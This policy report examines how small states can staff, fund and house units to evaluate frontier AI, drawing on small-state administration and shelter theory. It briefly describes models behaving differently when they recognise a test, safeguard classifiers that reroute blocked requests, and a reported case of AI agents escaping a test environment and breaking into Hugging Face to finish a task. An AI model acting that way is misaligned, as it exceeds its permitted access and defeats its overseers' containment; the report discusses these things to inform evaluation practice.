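# How small states can build capacity to evaluate and govern frontier AI

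## Why smallness makes frontier AI hard to assess

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the group changes every few months as developers release new models. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, whereas older systems mostly did one job, such as reading X-rays. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and people elsewhere usually use the models over the internet, on computers the developer controls. A customer abroad can lose that access, as happened in June 2026. Some developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

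Evaluation is structured testing of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help an amateur break into a power company's network. An evaluator turns that worry into a set of tasks, decides what counts as success, runs the model on each task many times and compares the results with what people manage without it. Specialists call this a dangerous-capability evaluation. The score depends partly on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to draw out the model's full ability with prompts, tools and computing time, so a low score can result from either a weak model or poor elicitation. Models can also recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently than they would in ordinary use. A government will therefore find it hard to interpret a test report without someone who has the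 skills to run the test.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models, in some cases before their release and by agreement with the developer, and advises ministers on what the results mean. It employs machine-learning researchers, software engineers, and experts in the relevant dangers, such as biologists and computer security specialists. Britain founded the first one in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. This arrangement suits a state that can hire scores of specialists and keep each of them on a single subject, which many states cannot do. Their difficulty is much older than AI, and scholars have written about small states and their administrations since the 1950s.

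### How small is small

"Small state" has no agreed meaning. Randma-Liiv (2002), in *Small States and Bureaucracy*, uses the term only for countries with fewer than 2 million inhabitants, which included 49 of the 188 United Nations members in 1999. She notes that economists and political scientists set the limit as high as 20 million. Thorhallsson (2018), in *Studying small states*, found that most work in those two disciplines sets it at 10 or 15 million, though some scholars set it at 1 million.

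The Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that Singapore helped to found in 1992, is for countries with fewer than ten million people, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2020). It had 108 members in April 2026, when the ministry announced a visit by UN ambassadors (*Visit to Singapore by Permanent Representatives to the United Nations*, 2026). The threshold is loose in practice, since the visit included the ambassadors of Senegal and Zambia, which each have well over 15 million people.

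The cut-offs differ because researchers want to explain different things. Economists care about the size of the home market and the dependence on trade that follows from a small one, while scholars of public administration care about how many people could fill a post and how often those people run into each other. Randma-Liiv follows the anthropologist Burton Benedict, who measured a society by the number and quality of the relationships in it. Benedict left out Luxembourg and Monaco because both are so close to their neighbours that they work as parts of a larger society. This matters for hiring, because a ministry in Luxembourg can look for an AI specialist in a labour market far larger than the country itself, which is harder for a ministry in Reykjavik.

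Thorhallsson also describes scholars who treat smallness as relative. Denmark, for example, is the weaker partner when it deals with Germany and the stronger one when it deals with Iceland. By that reasoning, almost every country is small when it deals with the United States over AI, and much current writing on "middle powers" starts from roughly this idea. Chatham House, a research institute in London, describes middle powers in AI as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it. Canada and France fit this description, but either can staff a full safety institute. Small states differ from them because their populations and administrations are too small to staff most specialised functions in depth.

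On this test, a country of one million is small in nearly everything. A country of five million, such as Norway or New Zealand, falls outside Randma-Liiv's group and can staff a central bank or a food-safety agency well. But the skill of evaluating frontier AI is so rare that such a country may have only a handful of people with it, and in this field it will probably meet the same problems as Estonia or Malta.

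### What smallness does to an administration

Randma-Liiv's paper synthesizes earlier work, much of it written in the 1970s and 1980s about island states and small members of the Commonwealth. It does not measure how large each effect is. But the same patterns recur across regions, and several are directly relevant to testing AI.

A small state needs most of the kinds of specialist that a large state needs, but fewer of each, and sometimes it has too little work for even one. Randma-Liiv gives the example of an organisation that must employ an archivist although it has little archival work. Governments respond by creating multifunctional posts, which combine duties that a larger administration would divide among several people. Small administrations tend to fold functions such as planning and inspection into other jobs, and evaluating AI is a kind of inspection. Whoever holds a combined post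 is likely to put their own specialism first. A lawyer responsible for data protection, procurement and AI, for example, would probably read the developer's terms closely and skim the test results.

A government could instead split the work into part-time posts and hire an expert for each. Randma-Liiv thinks this would often be easier than finding one person with every skill, but it creates conflicts of interest because part-time officials also work elsewhere. An AI expert's other employer will often be a company that sells or uses the systems being tested.

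Even specialists who get a full-time post may have no colleagues in their field. Selwyn, cited by Randma-Liiv, used the phrase "professional loneliness" to describe experts in small countries who lack the associations, journals and conferences that keep their counterparts abroad up to date. This isolation is a bigger problem in AI than in slow-moving fields, because testing methods can go out of date within months and an evaluator with nobody to talk to may not notice.

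Small governments also tend to create jobs because somebody talented is available, and the jobholder then decides much of what the job is. Randma-Liiv thinks that where the supply of people is so limited, it may be better to define posts around real skills than to define ideal jobs for people who do not exist. But a small organisation has few senior posts, so good officials reach the top early and then move to larger organisations or larger countries. The next in line may have quite different qualifications, so a country can lose its whole capacity to evaluate AI when one person resigns.

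Randma-Liiv's most awkward finding is that small states can struggle to judge their own experts. When a government creates a new kind of specialist post, it may have nobody who can write the job description, so it recruits on vague criteria and lets the recruit settle the duties. If the country has only one or two people in the field, nobody local can then say whether the work is any good. Social closeness makes this worse, since managers tend to be generous when they appraise people they will keep meeting for years, at work and outside it. She cites several writers who argue that individuals, and in some cases whole units, have got away with poor performance for this reason.

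This weakness matters in AI evaluation because of the problem of elicitation. When a report says that a model showed no dangerous ability, the report may be right, or the tester may have lacked the skill to draw the ability out. Other specialists in a large institute can challenge the result, but a minister in a small state may have no way to tell the two cases apart. Less skilled evaluators will also tend to produce more reassuring reports, because they miss abilities that others would find.

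### The reply: small administrations are quick

Twenty-three years after that paper, its author co-wrote one that views some of the same traits more favourably. *Small states as poster children of robust governance?* (Randma-Liiv and Sarapuu, 2025) argues that small states have long lived with turbulence that is new to larger states, and have developed habits that help them cope. It lists as strengths multifunctional posts, pragmatic choice of priorities, close networks among public leaders, public trust and "bricolage", or making do with the tools at hand. Officials who already do several jobs can take on another, and those who know their colleagues can go directly to the right person.

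Thorhallsson (2025), in *Crisis management in small states*, makes a similar case and stresses how often politicians and experts talk in a small administration. He concedes that small states are more prone to react to a crisis than to anticipate it, that their agencies quarrel when nobody has planned who does what, and that a lot depends on the personal qualities of a few leaders.

Thorhallsson and nine co-authors then examined these claims against the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic in seven Nordic countries and territories. In one paper, *The effect of size and the Nordic states' responses* (2025), Ackrén, Hokkala and colleagues found that the smaller places were more likely to begin by reacting but were also quick to adapt. The Faroe Islands, with some 55,000 people, had no pandemic plan, but officials already knew who was good at what and could phone them. After a first wave in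 March 2020, the islands were free of infection by 9 May. Iceland had been planning since 2005, and people who had prepared together for years coordinated its response, but it still relied on other countries for analysis. One of its epidemiologists thought masks had little value until Norwegian research showed that they worked, and the government then changed its measures.

*Cooperation problems and bureaucratic infighting in small states* (2025), by Ackrén, Hokkala and colleagues, traces most of the friction between agencies in Norway, Sweden and Finland to unclear mandates. Finland lost four weeks in preparing to join a European purchasing agreement because departments within one ministry each assumed the other was handling it. Greenland and the Faroe Islands had less of this friction but ran short of people. Ackrén and colleagues describe the danger facing the very smallest administrations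 in a long crisis as "exhaustion", and they urge scholars to stop treating small states as a single group.

This evidence has limits. The studies are narrative comparisons, and the three smallest cases are islands, which could control who came in. Two of them, Greenland and the Faroe Islands, are self-governing parts of the Danish realm rather than sovereign states. Iceland has about 400,000 people and the next largest country has more than five million, so the comparison includes no case of one or two million, the size of many small states. Bernhardsdóttir and Thorhallsson (2025), in their *Editorial introduction* to the studies, conclude that scale matters but that institutional design and leadership shape its effects, which seems to be about as much as seven cases can support.

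A larger doubt is whether the Nordic pandemic record carries over to AI evaluation at all. In the pandemic everyone could see the emergency, other work could wait, and every country had at least some doctors and epidemiologists to call on. Evaluation is ongoing work that is most useful before anything has gone wrong, and a small state may have no experts in it. The Nordic record is fair evidence that a small government could respond quickly to an AI incident, but much weaker evidence that it could keep up a testing programme year after year, since the smallest administrations struggled to anticipate problems and sustain their efforts.

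### Shelter

*The Theory of Shelter* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2018) argues that small states have structural weaknesses, including a small diplomatic service, a narrow economy and a limited supply of home-grown ideas, and that they compensate by seeking shelter, meaning political, economic or societal support from larger states or international organisations.

Political shelter is military or diplomatic backing, as well as the protection that international rules give a weak country. Economic shelter can be loans, investment, a shared currency or access to a larger market. Societal shelter is the flow of people and ideas from abroad, including the education that a small country cannot provide for itself. Political shelter might help a small state get access to a model. Societal shelter may matter more for the evaluation itself, because there the state mainly lacks knowledge.

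Thorhallsson and Steinsson also write that shelter makes a crisis less likely, brings assistance during one, and supports recovery afterwards. Their example is the financial crash of 2008, when Ireland, which belonged to the European Union and the euro, received help sooner than Iceland, which belonged to neither. The sequence fits AI well enough, though they did not have it in mind. A partner with a strong institute might warn a small state that a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, lend it analysts during an attack that exploits such a flaw, and help it rebuild the damaged systems.

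A small state that relies on shelter may have to accept conditions that narrow its freedom of choice, and its citizens may come to see the arrangement as a surrender of sovereignty. It may also have to act against the image it prefers to project. Membership of international bodies takes up staff, which burdens the smallest states most. If a country has only two people who understand AI evaluation, they cannot run tests while they are attending meetings. Some kinds of shelter also require a state to be above a certain size. According to Thorhallsson's earlier review, many scholars and policy-makers regard San Marino, Monaco, Liechtenstein and Andorra as too small to join the European Union because they could not take an active part in its decisions, while Malta and Latvia manage without much difficulty.

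Changing providers also does not necessarily make shelter less burdensome. In *Do Small States Need 'Alliance Shelter'?*, Thorhallsson and Bailes (2017) considered the options for an independent Scotland, which could turn to NATO, the European Union, the United States and the rest of the United Kingdom. They expected different burdens, not necessarily lighter ones.

The experience of Sweden's municipalities suggests that small states which pool their AI analysts would still want a larger partner for times when they all need help at once. The smallest municipality has about 2,300 inhabitants and the same formal duties in a crisis as one with nearly 990,000, so small municipalities form clusters to help each other. Ackrén and colleagues report that these clusters work reasonably well in everyday emergencies. In the pandemic, however, every member needed help at the same time and none had any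 to spare, while the larger municipalities could draw on reserves. A new AI model also reaches every country at about the same time. The parallel is imperfect because, unlike a nurse's time, one test result can serve ten governments at once.

Shelter also exposes a small state to what international relations scholars call the alliance dilemma, which *Small states shelter diplomacy* (Pedersen, 2023) describes as a choice between the risks of entrapment and abandonment. Entrapment means being tied to a partner's policies when one's own interests differ, and abandonment means being left without the partner's support. A state can hide, opting out of parts of the cooperation to keep its autonomy but risking abandonment, or it can bandwagon, adapting to the stronger partner but risking entrapment. In AI, a government that adopts an ally's assessments wholesale leans towards entrapment, while one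 that keeps its distance may find that nobody shares findings with it. Pedersen presents shelter as a middle course between the two risks and applies the idea to Denmark's dealings with the European Union.

### Where the theory is in dispute

Pedersen also criticizes the theory as "theoretically underdeveloped", because its proponents had not specified which costs shelter protects against, or how useful shelter remains when the partners' preferences diverge. The second gap is the serious one for an official, since a partnership on AI is easy while both sides want the same thing. Thorhallsson and Steinsson's definition adds another difficulty. It counts a relationship as shelter only if its benefits to the small state exceed its costs, which excludes bad bargains and makes it hard to imagine evidence that shelter had failed.

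Other scholars doubt that need is the main motive. Thorhallsson reviews shelter theory alongside research on status-seeking, much of it about Norway, in which scholars argue that small states take on admirable tasks abroad to win notice and standing. A government might join an international testing exercise for that reason and learn little from it. Briffa and Högenauer (2025), in *From margins to momentum*, report that recent scholarship has moved beyond shelter to show small states using international institutions to advance their own agendas. They warn against overstating this and cite Patsy Lewis's work on the Caribbean, where history and the interests of powerful states have left small economies little room to choose.

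*Why shelter theory matters*, a chapter in a book that Thorhallsson edited, describes the theory as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified picture to compare real cases with. This is a sensible way to use it because much of the evidence comes from Iceland and its Nordic neighbours, with some work on Armenia, Cuba and Singapore. An ideal type can suggest good questions about a new field without predicting what will happen there.

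### When the provider is a company

Thorhallsson and Steinsson assume that states and international organisations provide shelter. In frontier AI, a company usually decides who gets access to a model, and the theory does little to explain why a company would provide shelter.

The war in Ukraine is the best-known case of companies in that role. After the Russian invasion of February 2022, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX helped keep the country's digital infrastructure running (University of Copenhagen, 2025). The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, studied what drew technology companies into supporting Ukraine, what held them back, and how states influenced those decisions. Amazon and Microsoft became targets for cyberattack when they began hosting Ukrainian systems, but according to The Strategist's *States vulnerable to foreign aggression embrace the cloud*, they also learned things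 from the attacks that improved the products they sell to everyone else. A country of two million at peace has less to offer such companies, because it is a minor customer and its troubles seldom make the news.

Shelter provided by a company also differs from the classic kind in other ways. A small state has a seat and usually a vote in an international organisation it belongs to, but as a company's customer it has only a contract. The company is subject to its own government, so the state is exposed to decisions by both. The state also relies on the company for access to the same model it wants to evaluate.

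Iceland faced a version of this last problem during the pandemic. Ackrén and colleagues recount that the government depended on deCODE Genetics, a private company in Reykjavik, to help fight the virus. Iceland's data protection agency found that deCODE had taken blood samples from patients before an ethics committee gave its approval. The company's director then told the prime minister in a statement that he was unsure about contributing further while the ruling stood. The prime minister publicly sided with the company against the independent agency, and deCODE continued to help. Ackrén and colleagues describe the episode as a clash between public health and privacy. They also blame the lack of a plan for how private companies should take part in civil defence, which a government could have settled beforehand.

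One dispute during a pandemic is weak evidence about AI companies, but the pressure came from dependence, and there is no obvious reason it would be weaker where the company is foreign and the regulator has less expertise. Africa at LSE's *Digital sovereignty is now the big goal for small states* (2025) describes many small states as already dependent on foreign-owned cloud providers for their digital services. GovInsider's *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, an opinion article about small island states, argues that automated surveillance runs too fast for a "three-person regulator" to follow, and that a government that depends on its vendors can keep the legal right to govern them after losing the practical means.

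## Choosing what to assess at home and who will do it

A state with few specialists has to decide which questions about AI it will answer itself. It can settle most cases by asking whether the answer would differ in another country and whether someone trustworthy already has it. A model's general ability to help with a biological attack is the same in Estonia as in Japan, so a second country would learn little by measuring it. But a model that explains benefit rules well in English may get them wrong in Estonian, and no foreign institute has much reason to check.

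Most of what large institutes study applies equally in any country. The research areas of Britain's AI Security Institute include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control (how to oversee systems that do not), autonomy, influence on people's views, and the resilience of society. Only safeguards, influence and resilience depend much on the country. A small state would struggle to repeat the rest well. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests can understate a model's ability in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A two-person team that reran such a test on a small budget would probably record a lower score for the model than the institute did.

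Whether a source is trustworthy depends on the question. The source should have tested the model version the state uses, tried hard to elicit the model's capabilities, described its method and had no stake in the result. Developers usually do well on the first two criteria but have a stake in the result.

### Eight questions for a state of 1.3 million

Suppose a coastal state of 1.3 million people has its own language and a single electricity grid operator. Its main hospital uses an AI note-taker, and its benefits office is about to replace a telephone line with an AI assistant. Officials have listed eight questions. The weeks of work in the table are illustrative guesses for the first year.

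| Question | Does the answer differ by country? | Does a trusted body have it? | What the state does | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the newest models help an amateur make a biological weapon? | No | In part | Reads foreign findings and briefs the health ministry | 2 |
| How soon do open-weight models catch up with closed ones at cyberattack? | No | Yes | Reads the answer and plans around it | 1 |
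| Do models behave differently when they recognise a test? | No | In part | Follows the research | 1 |
| Does the hospital's note-taker leave out drugs or allergies? | Yes | A neighbour has tested the same product in its own language | Borrows the test and repeats a sample | 4 |
| Do safeguards hold when someone asks for dangerous help in the national language? | Yes | No | Tests at home | 10 |
| Does the benefits assistant state the law correctly? | Yes | No | Tests before signing the contract and after updates | 14 |
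| Could an attacker using a current model get into the grid operator's network? | In part | For the model's skill, but not for the network | Takes the skill from foreign findings and tests the network with the operator | 16 |
| Which public services would stop if a supplier withdrew its model? | Yes | No | Makes an inventory | 5 |

The total is 53 weeks. Two people who each work 44 weeks a year, and spend half of that on advice, meetings and administration, have 44 weeks between them for assessment. The state therefore has to drop a question or hand it to another body. The grid question is the obvious one to hand over, because the national cybersecurity agency probably already knows the operator. That leaves 37 weeks of work and seven in reserve for anything unforeseen.

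The grid question also shows why officials should split a question into parts before sorting them. A model's ability to find software flaws is the same everywhere, but the number of flaws the grid operator has left unfixed varies by country. Questions about elections can be split in a similar way. The British institute has published a large study of how AI models persuade people, but the study can't show whether this state's election authority would notice a campaign of false messages in the national language.

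Findings from evaluators elsewhere can be directly useful. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The grid operator can use this to estimate roughly how long it has to prepare. If a closed model shows a worrying new ability, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar ability within about half a year. However, two models are weak evidence for a forecast, and the gap seems to be narrowing.

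One objection to this way of sorting is that a government needs some of the expertise it lacks to know whom to trust. That is a good reason to employ at least one person who has run serious tests, even if most of the job is reading. Another objection is that an error at one respected institute will mislead every government that relies on it. A small unit can reduce that risk by occasionally rerunning a cheap part of a published test and asking the institute about any difference in the results.

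The sorting also goes out of date. A model's weakness in a small language may disappear with the next release, and a new contract can make a remote question urgent. Officials should probably redo the list every six months and remove any question whose answer would not change a decision.

### What small states do now

*Small States, Big Signals* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme, draws on workshops, meetings and visits in eleven countries and territories to describe how small administrations handle AI. It reports that officials make many of the most consequential decisions outside any AI policy, when they choose a supplier, sign a contract, accept a software update or start using an AI tool at work without guidance. An evaluation unit that spends its time on the national strategy will miss most of these decisions. It needs to know what the government is about to buy and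 which updates could change the model inside a service people already use.

Trinidad and Tobago, which took part, has about 1.4 million people and is close in size to the invented state. In a paper on the country two months later, UNDP reported that people there saw procurement as a way to govern AI without waiting for new laws, because a ministry can already put conditions in its contracts. Several institutions share oversight of AI, which makes coordination harder. This is useful evidence of how officials see their problems, but all eleven places had joined a UNDP programme, and UNDP did not measure whether stricter procurement led to safer systems.

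UNDP also assesses individual countries, and its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 of these assessments, with ten more under way. UNDP says the assessments now check whether a country has the tools, safeguards and skills to anticipate and respond to AI risks. A government that has been assessed can use the results as a first inventory.

The other main guide is the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) compiled with Rwanda's technology ministry. It collects examples from members of the Forum of Small States, 24 of which gave feedback or contributed. Members said they lacked funding, data, expertise and a home market big enough for economies of scale. They also wanted to share governance frameworks and testing tools. Singapore offers two free toolkits, AI Verify for older kinds of AI and Project Moonshot for generative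 models. Moonshot includes tests that suit different languages and cultures. A small unit could start by testing the benefits assistant with Moonshot and add its own questions about national law.

Neither source gives much help with frontier risks. UNDP's findings are about AI that governments are adopting and do not cover dangerous capabilities. IMDA's playbook mentions cyberattacks only as an example of a risk and does not cover biological weapons, evaluation awareness or access to unreleased models. It is also more than two years old, which is a long time in this field. An official can use both sources for the home questions in the table, but will have to rely on the large institutes for the others.

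### Teams of two, five and twelve

The teams suggested below are based on the tasks in the table. A state should adapt them to the people it can hire.

| Staff | Roles | What the team can do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | An evaluator who has run tests before; an analyst who knows procurement and public services | One home assessment at a time, and briefings on foreign findings | Regular international work; cover during an incident |
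| 5 | A head who also tests; two evaluators; a security specialist; a specialist in language and public services who also handles contracts | Two or three assessments at once, one joint exercise a year, and a second opinion on every result | Its own dangerous-capability tests |
| 12 | A head; four evaluators; an engineer for computing and test software; two security specialists; a biosecurity adviser; a language specialist; a contracts lawyer; an international liaison officer | Regular retesting, incident cover, and a leading part in a joint exercise | Large tests in biology or autonomy without a partner |

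A new unit should hire the evaluator first. Governments are used to hiring policy officers and know how to judge them, so the unit can easily end up with two people who write well about AI but cannot run a test. The analyst matters too, because the evaluator may not know when a contract comes up for renewal or who can stop it.

Expanding a team from two people to five probably helps more than expanding it from five to twelve. A team of five can include two evaluators and a head who also runs tests, so someone can challenge a reassuring result before it reaches the minister. Seven more people would let the team cover more areas and sustain its work for longer, but a state of 1.3 million people might get those benefits more cheaply from a joint body.

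### What other countries spend

The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) announced an additional £120 million for it in October, which may cover several years. The institute can afford specialised posts, such as the *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* it advertised for in August. A five-person unit would have to give that work to someone who already has other duties.

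Britain has about 69 million people, so £66 million is roughly 95 pence per resident. At the same rate, the state of 1.3 million would spend about £1.2 million a year. If each member of staff costs £150,000, including travel, computing and fees for using models, that pays for eight people. A small state can therefore match British spending per resident and still be unable to run the most expensive tests, because a test costs the same whatever the country's population.

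In Singapore, which has about six million people, IMDA sets policy and deals with other governments, while the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University does the technical work. The centre has $50 million for five years from October 2022, or about $10 million a year, but this also pays for research grants and for work with companies on other technologies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute does not give its own headcount and mentions only the centre's aim of training 100 researchers in digital trust.

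The institute's choice of subjects is easier to copy than its budget. It focuses on AI agents and on failures that appear only outside English, and it shares much of the testing with partners in Japan, Canada and South Korea. A smaller state should be careful about copying anything else, because Singapore has unusually many specialists. According to RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), the government wants to triple Singapore's AI workforce to 15,000.

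Kenya, with more than 50 million people, is not a small state, but it shows that a small office can give a country a role in international AI governance. President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024, as Opoku recounts in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*. Later that year Thigo represented Kenya at the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Kenya was the network's only African founding member.

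In June 2026 the Kenyan cabinet set up a standing committee on AI to steer strategy and coordinate policy, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Njaaga (2026), in *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*, put the cost of the five-year national strategy at 152 billion shillings, more than $1 billion. That covers research, training and public services, but the figure doesn't show how many people test models for the government. Trinidad and Tobago has a Ministry of Public Administration and Artificial Intelligence and is drafting a national framework, but UNDP gives no figures for staff or funding.

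Data protection authorities may be the closest guide to how many AI evaluators very small states could employ. Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, wrote in GovInsider that these authorities have between one and five technical staff in small island states. He concludes that no island country of a few hundred thousand people will ever audit a frontier model alone. He is almost certainly right about audits for dangerous capabilities. But one competent evaluator could check a benefits assistant, and judging by Shareef's figures, even the smallest states might find such a person.

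### Where to house the unit

A cybersecurity agency already has secure computers, staff on call at night and links with foreign services. But it will tend to see AI as a source of attacks, and it may classify results that a hospital needs to read. A digital government agency knows what ministries are buying, but it often wants the purchases to go ahead. A data protection authority has independence and legal powers, but its few technical staff are already busy. A university can pay outside the civil service scale and attract researchers, but it cannot compel a ministry to hand over a contract.

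A team of two should probably sit in the digital agency, if it can report to someone other than the head of purchasing, such as the national auditor. Two people in separate buildings would lose the main benefit of working together. A team of five or more could adopt Singapore's arrangement, with testers in a university and a small policy group in government.

Governments should check the independence of universities more closely where public money is scarce. The International Science Council (2026) found that most AI research funding in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. A department whose laboratory depends on a developer should not be the only evaluator of that developer's model.

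Government reorganisation is another risk. In July 2026 the new British government decided to disband the department that housed the AI Security Institute. A member of the House of Lords warned that such changes take 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported. A three-person unit could easily disappear in a similar reorganisation. A small state can lower that risk by writing the unit's duties into law or giving it its own budget line.

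### Where the people come from

Universities are the slowest source. Estonia has introduced a master's programme in data science and AI and added doctoral scholarships, and Rwanda brought in Carnegie Mellon University in 2011 to teach master's degrees in Kigali. IMDA's playbook presents both as ways to supply the whole economy. Most graduates will go to companies, and few will have learned to test a model for dangerous behaviour. A cheaper step is to fund one or two doctoral students to work on the unit's questions, such as safeguards in the national language, and offer them jobs afterwards.

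Short courses are useful for other officials. Singapore runs one-week programmes for officials from small states, and more than 25 countries had taken part by 2024. A week is enough to teach a procurement officer what to ask a supplier, but not enough to train an evaluator.

Secondments work better for the evaluators themselves. Six months in a large institute would teach someone how experienced testers design a task, and give them colleagues to call later. A secondment takes away half of a two-person team, so it makes sense to send the first recruit abroad before the unit opens, and to agree beforehand how long they will work for the unit after they return. A placement with a developer can teach as much, but that person should not evaluate the company's models for a year or two afterwards.

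Citizens abroad may be the most neglected source of expertise. A country of 1.3 million might have only a handful of people in AI companies and foreign universities, and most of them will not move home for a civil service salary. But some would spend a few days a year helping to write a job description, interview candidates or review a test. Their help addresses the problem Randma-Liiv described, that a small state may have nobody who can judge its first expert. Employers may restrict what these people can discuss, and anyone who works for a developer should not review tests of its models. Some countries organise this kind of help for cyber defence through volunteer reserves.

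### When someone leaves

If each member of a team of four has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that all four stay is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the chance that at least one leaves is 59%. The 20% is an assumption, though a plausible one for people AI companies want to hire.

A departure does the most harm when nobody else can do that person's work. If only one person can run the benefits test, the state has a 20% chance of losing that ability within a year and a 49% chance within three. If two people can run it, the state loses the ability only if both leave in the same year, which has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2). If each of the four team members has a task that nobody else can do, the chance of losing the ability to do at least one task is 59% a year. If they work in two pairs and each pair shares its tasks, the chance falls to 8%.

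These calculations assume that people leave independently of one another, which is often false in a small team. A single grant may pay everyone's salary. A foreign company that hires one evaluator may ask her to recommend colleagues, and those who stay take on her work and may soon leave too.

Suppose instead that the team in the example has a 10% chance each year of losing everyone at once, perhaps because its grant ends, and that ordinary departures are rarer, so each person's total risk of leaving is still 20%. The chance that both members of a pair leave rises from 4% to 11%, and the chance that all four leave rises from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 10. But the chance that at least one of the four leaves in a given year falls from 59% to 44%, so the team would look more stable even though it is much more likely to lose all its members in the same year.

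Cross-training helps less when the whole team depends on one source of money or one minister. The state should also stagger the end dates of contracts, draw salaries from more than one budget, and keep test code and notes on government systems. Twice a year, each person should run a colleague's test using only the written instructions, and the team should revise the instructions if that person can't complete it.

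Large bodies lose people too. In mid-2026 the British institute had Adam Beaumont as interim director and Jade Leung as chief technology officer. Leung became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete and Burnikell were the institute's directors by 30 November, when they signed its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). An organisation with more than 100 technical staff can keep testing through such changes, but in a unit of four, the head may also be one of only two people who know how to test.

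### Signs of a unit that exists only on paper

Announcing an evaluation unit is easy, and a minister or auditor may later need to find out whether it does anything. They can start with the budget. A unit that tests models pays for access to them, so a budget with salaries and travel but no model fees or computing suggests that nobody is testing. It is also a warning sign if everyone on the staff list has another main job.

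The unit should be able to produce the records of its most recent test, including the prompts, the model version, the date and the answers it marked as wrong. If that test is more than six months old, the model has probably changed since. The unit should also be able to name a decision its work changed, such as whether to add a contract clause, delay a launch or warn a hospital. A unit that mostly reads foreign findings can pass this check with a dated briefing and evidence that someone acted on it.

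A country can have seats on international bodies, a published strategy and a well-known head without a single evaluator, so these are weak evidence that it can evaluate AI. The best check is to ask the staff to rerun a small test on a day when the person who designed it is away.

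## Getting access to frontier models

An evaluation unit can test only what a developer lets it use. An ordinary paid account is enough for most domestic questions, such as whether a benefits assistant states the law correctly. Testing a model's most dangerous abilities requires more access, and for each increase the unit needs permission and tighter security of its own.

### Levels of access

| Level | What an evaluator can test | Who grants it | Security it demands |
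|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The model as customers meet it, with safeguards on | The company, to almost any paying customer | Safe storage of account keys |
| Vetted access to a restricted model | Abilities the company keeps from the public | The company, after checks, if its government allows it | The company's own requirements for staff and computers |
| Pre-release access | A model and its safeguards while the company can still change them | The company, by agreement | Secrecy about unreleased products |
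| Safeguards removed | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | The company, to a few testers | A sealed test environment with people watching |
| Hosting on national soil | The same as through the interface, but with data that stay in the country | The company, if its government allows the export | A secure local data centre |
| Weights | The model's internal workings and the effects of retraining it | Nobody, for open-weight models; the company, for closed ones | For closed models, protection against theft by foreign states |

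The order is only approximate. A company could host a model inside a country and still refuse to remove its safeguards, and anyone can download an open-weight model without passing through the other levels.

Testing through the public interface is cheap, but the results can mislead an inexperienced tester. Anthropic screens requests to its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous questions and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a blocked request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. An automated test that ignored the notice would record the weaker model's answers as Fable 5's. Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so they may block routine defensive work, such as checking a grid operator's software for flaws. The company changed the classifiers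 in June 2026 but kept the model's name, so tests from early June and from July could give different results.

Even this level needs some security. METR, a non-profit evaluator to which Anthropic gives employee-like access, reported in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which let software use a model through someone's account. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. METR had recently raised about $71 million in commitments, so a unit with a tiny fraction of that should not expect to be safer.

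Some models are never released to the public. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and Anthropic gives it only to organisations it has vetted. A tester with access to both could estimate how much of Fable 5's good behaviour comes from its safeguards. Testing Fable 5 alone would show little about what the model could do for someone who got round those safeguards.

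Pre-release testing takes a lot of labour. Before the launch of Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent a combined thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The two-person unit in the earlier example has 44 weeks a year for assessment, or about 1,760 hours, so it could have done only a small part of this work. A useful contribution would have been to check whether the safeguards held in its own language, which a large institute is less likely to do.

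Tests without safeguards can do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software, to complete their task (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). If this can happen to a leading developer, a team of two should leave such tests on the strongest models to a larger institute.

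For most small states, access to weights will mean open-weight models. With enough computing power, a unit can retrain one, remove its safeguards and keep a copy that nobody can change or withdraw. But open-weight models are roughly six months behind the frontier in their ability to carry out cyberattacks, judging by the AI Security Institute's comparison of open and closed models.

### How access to Mythos opened, closed and reopened

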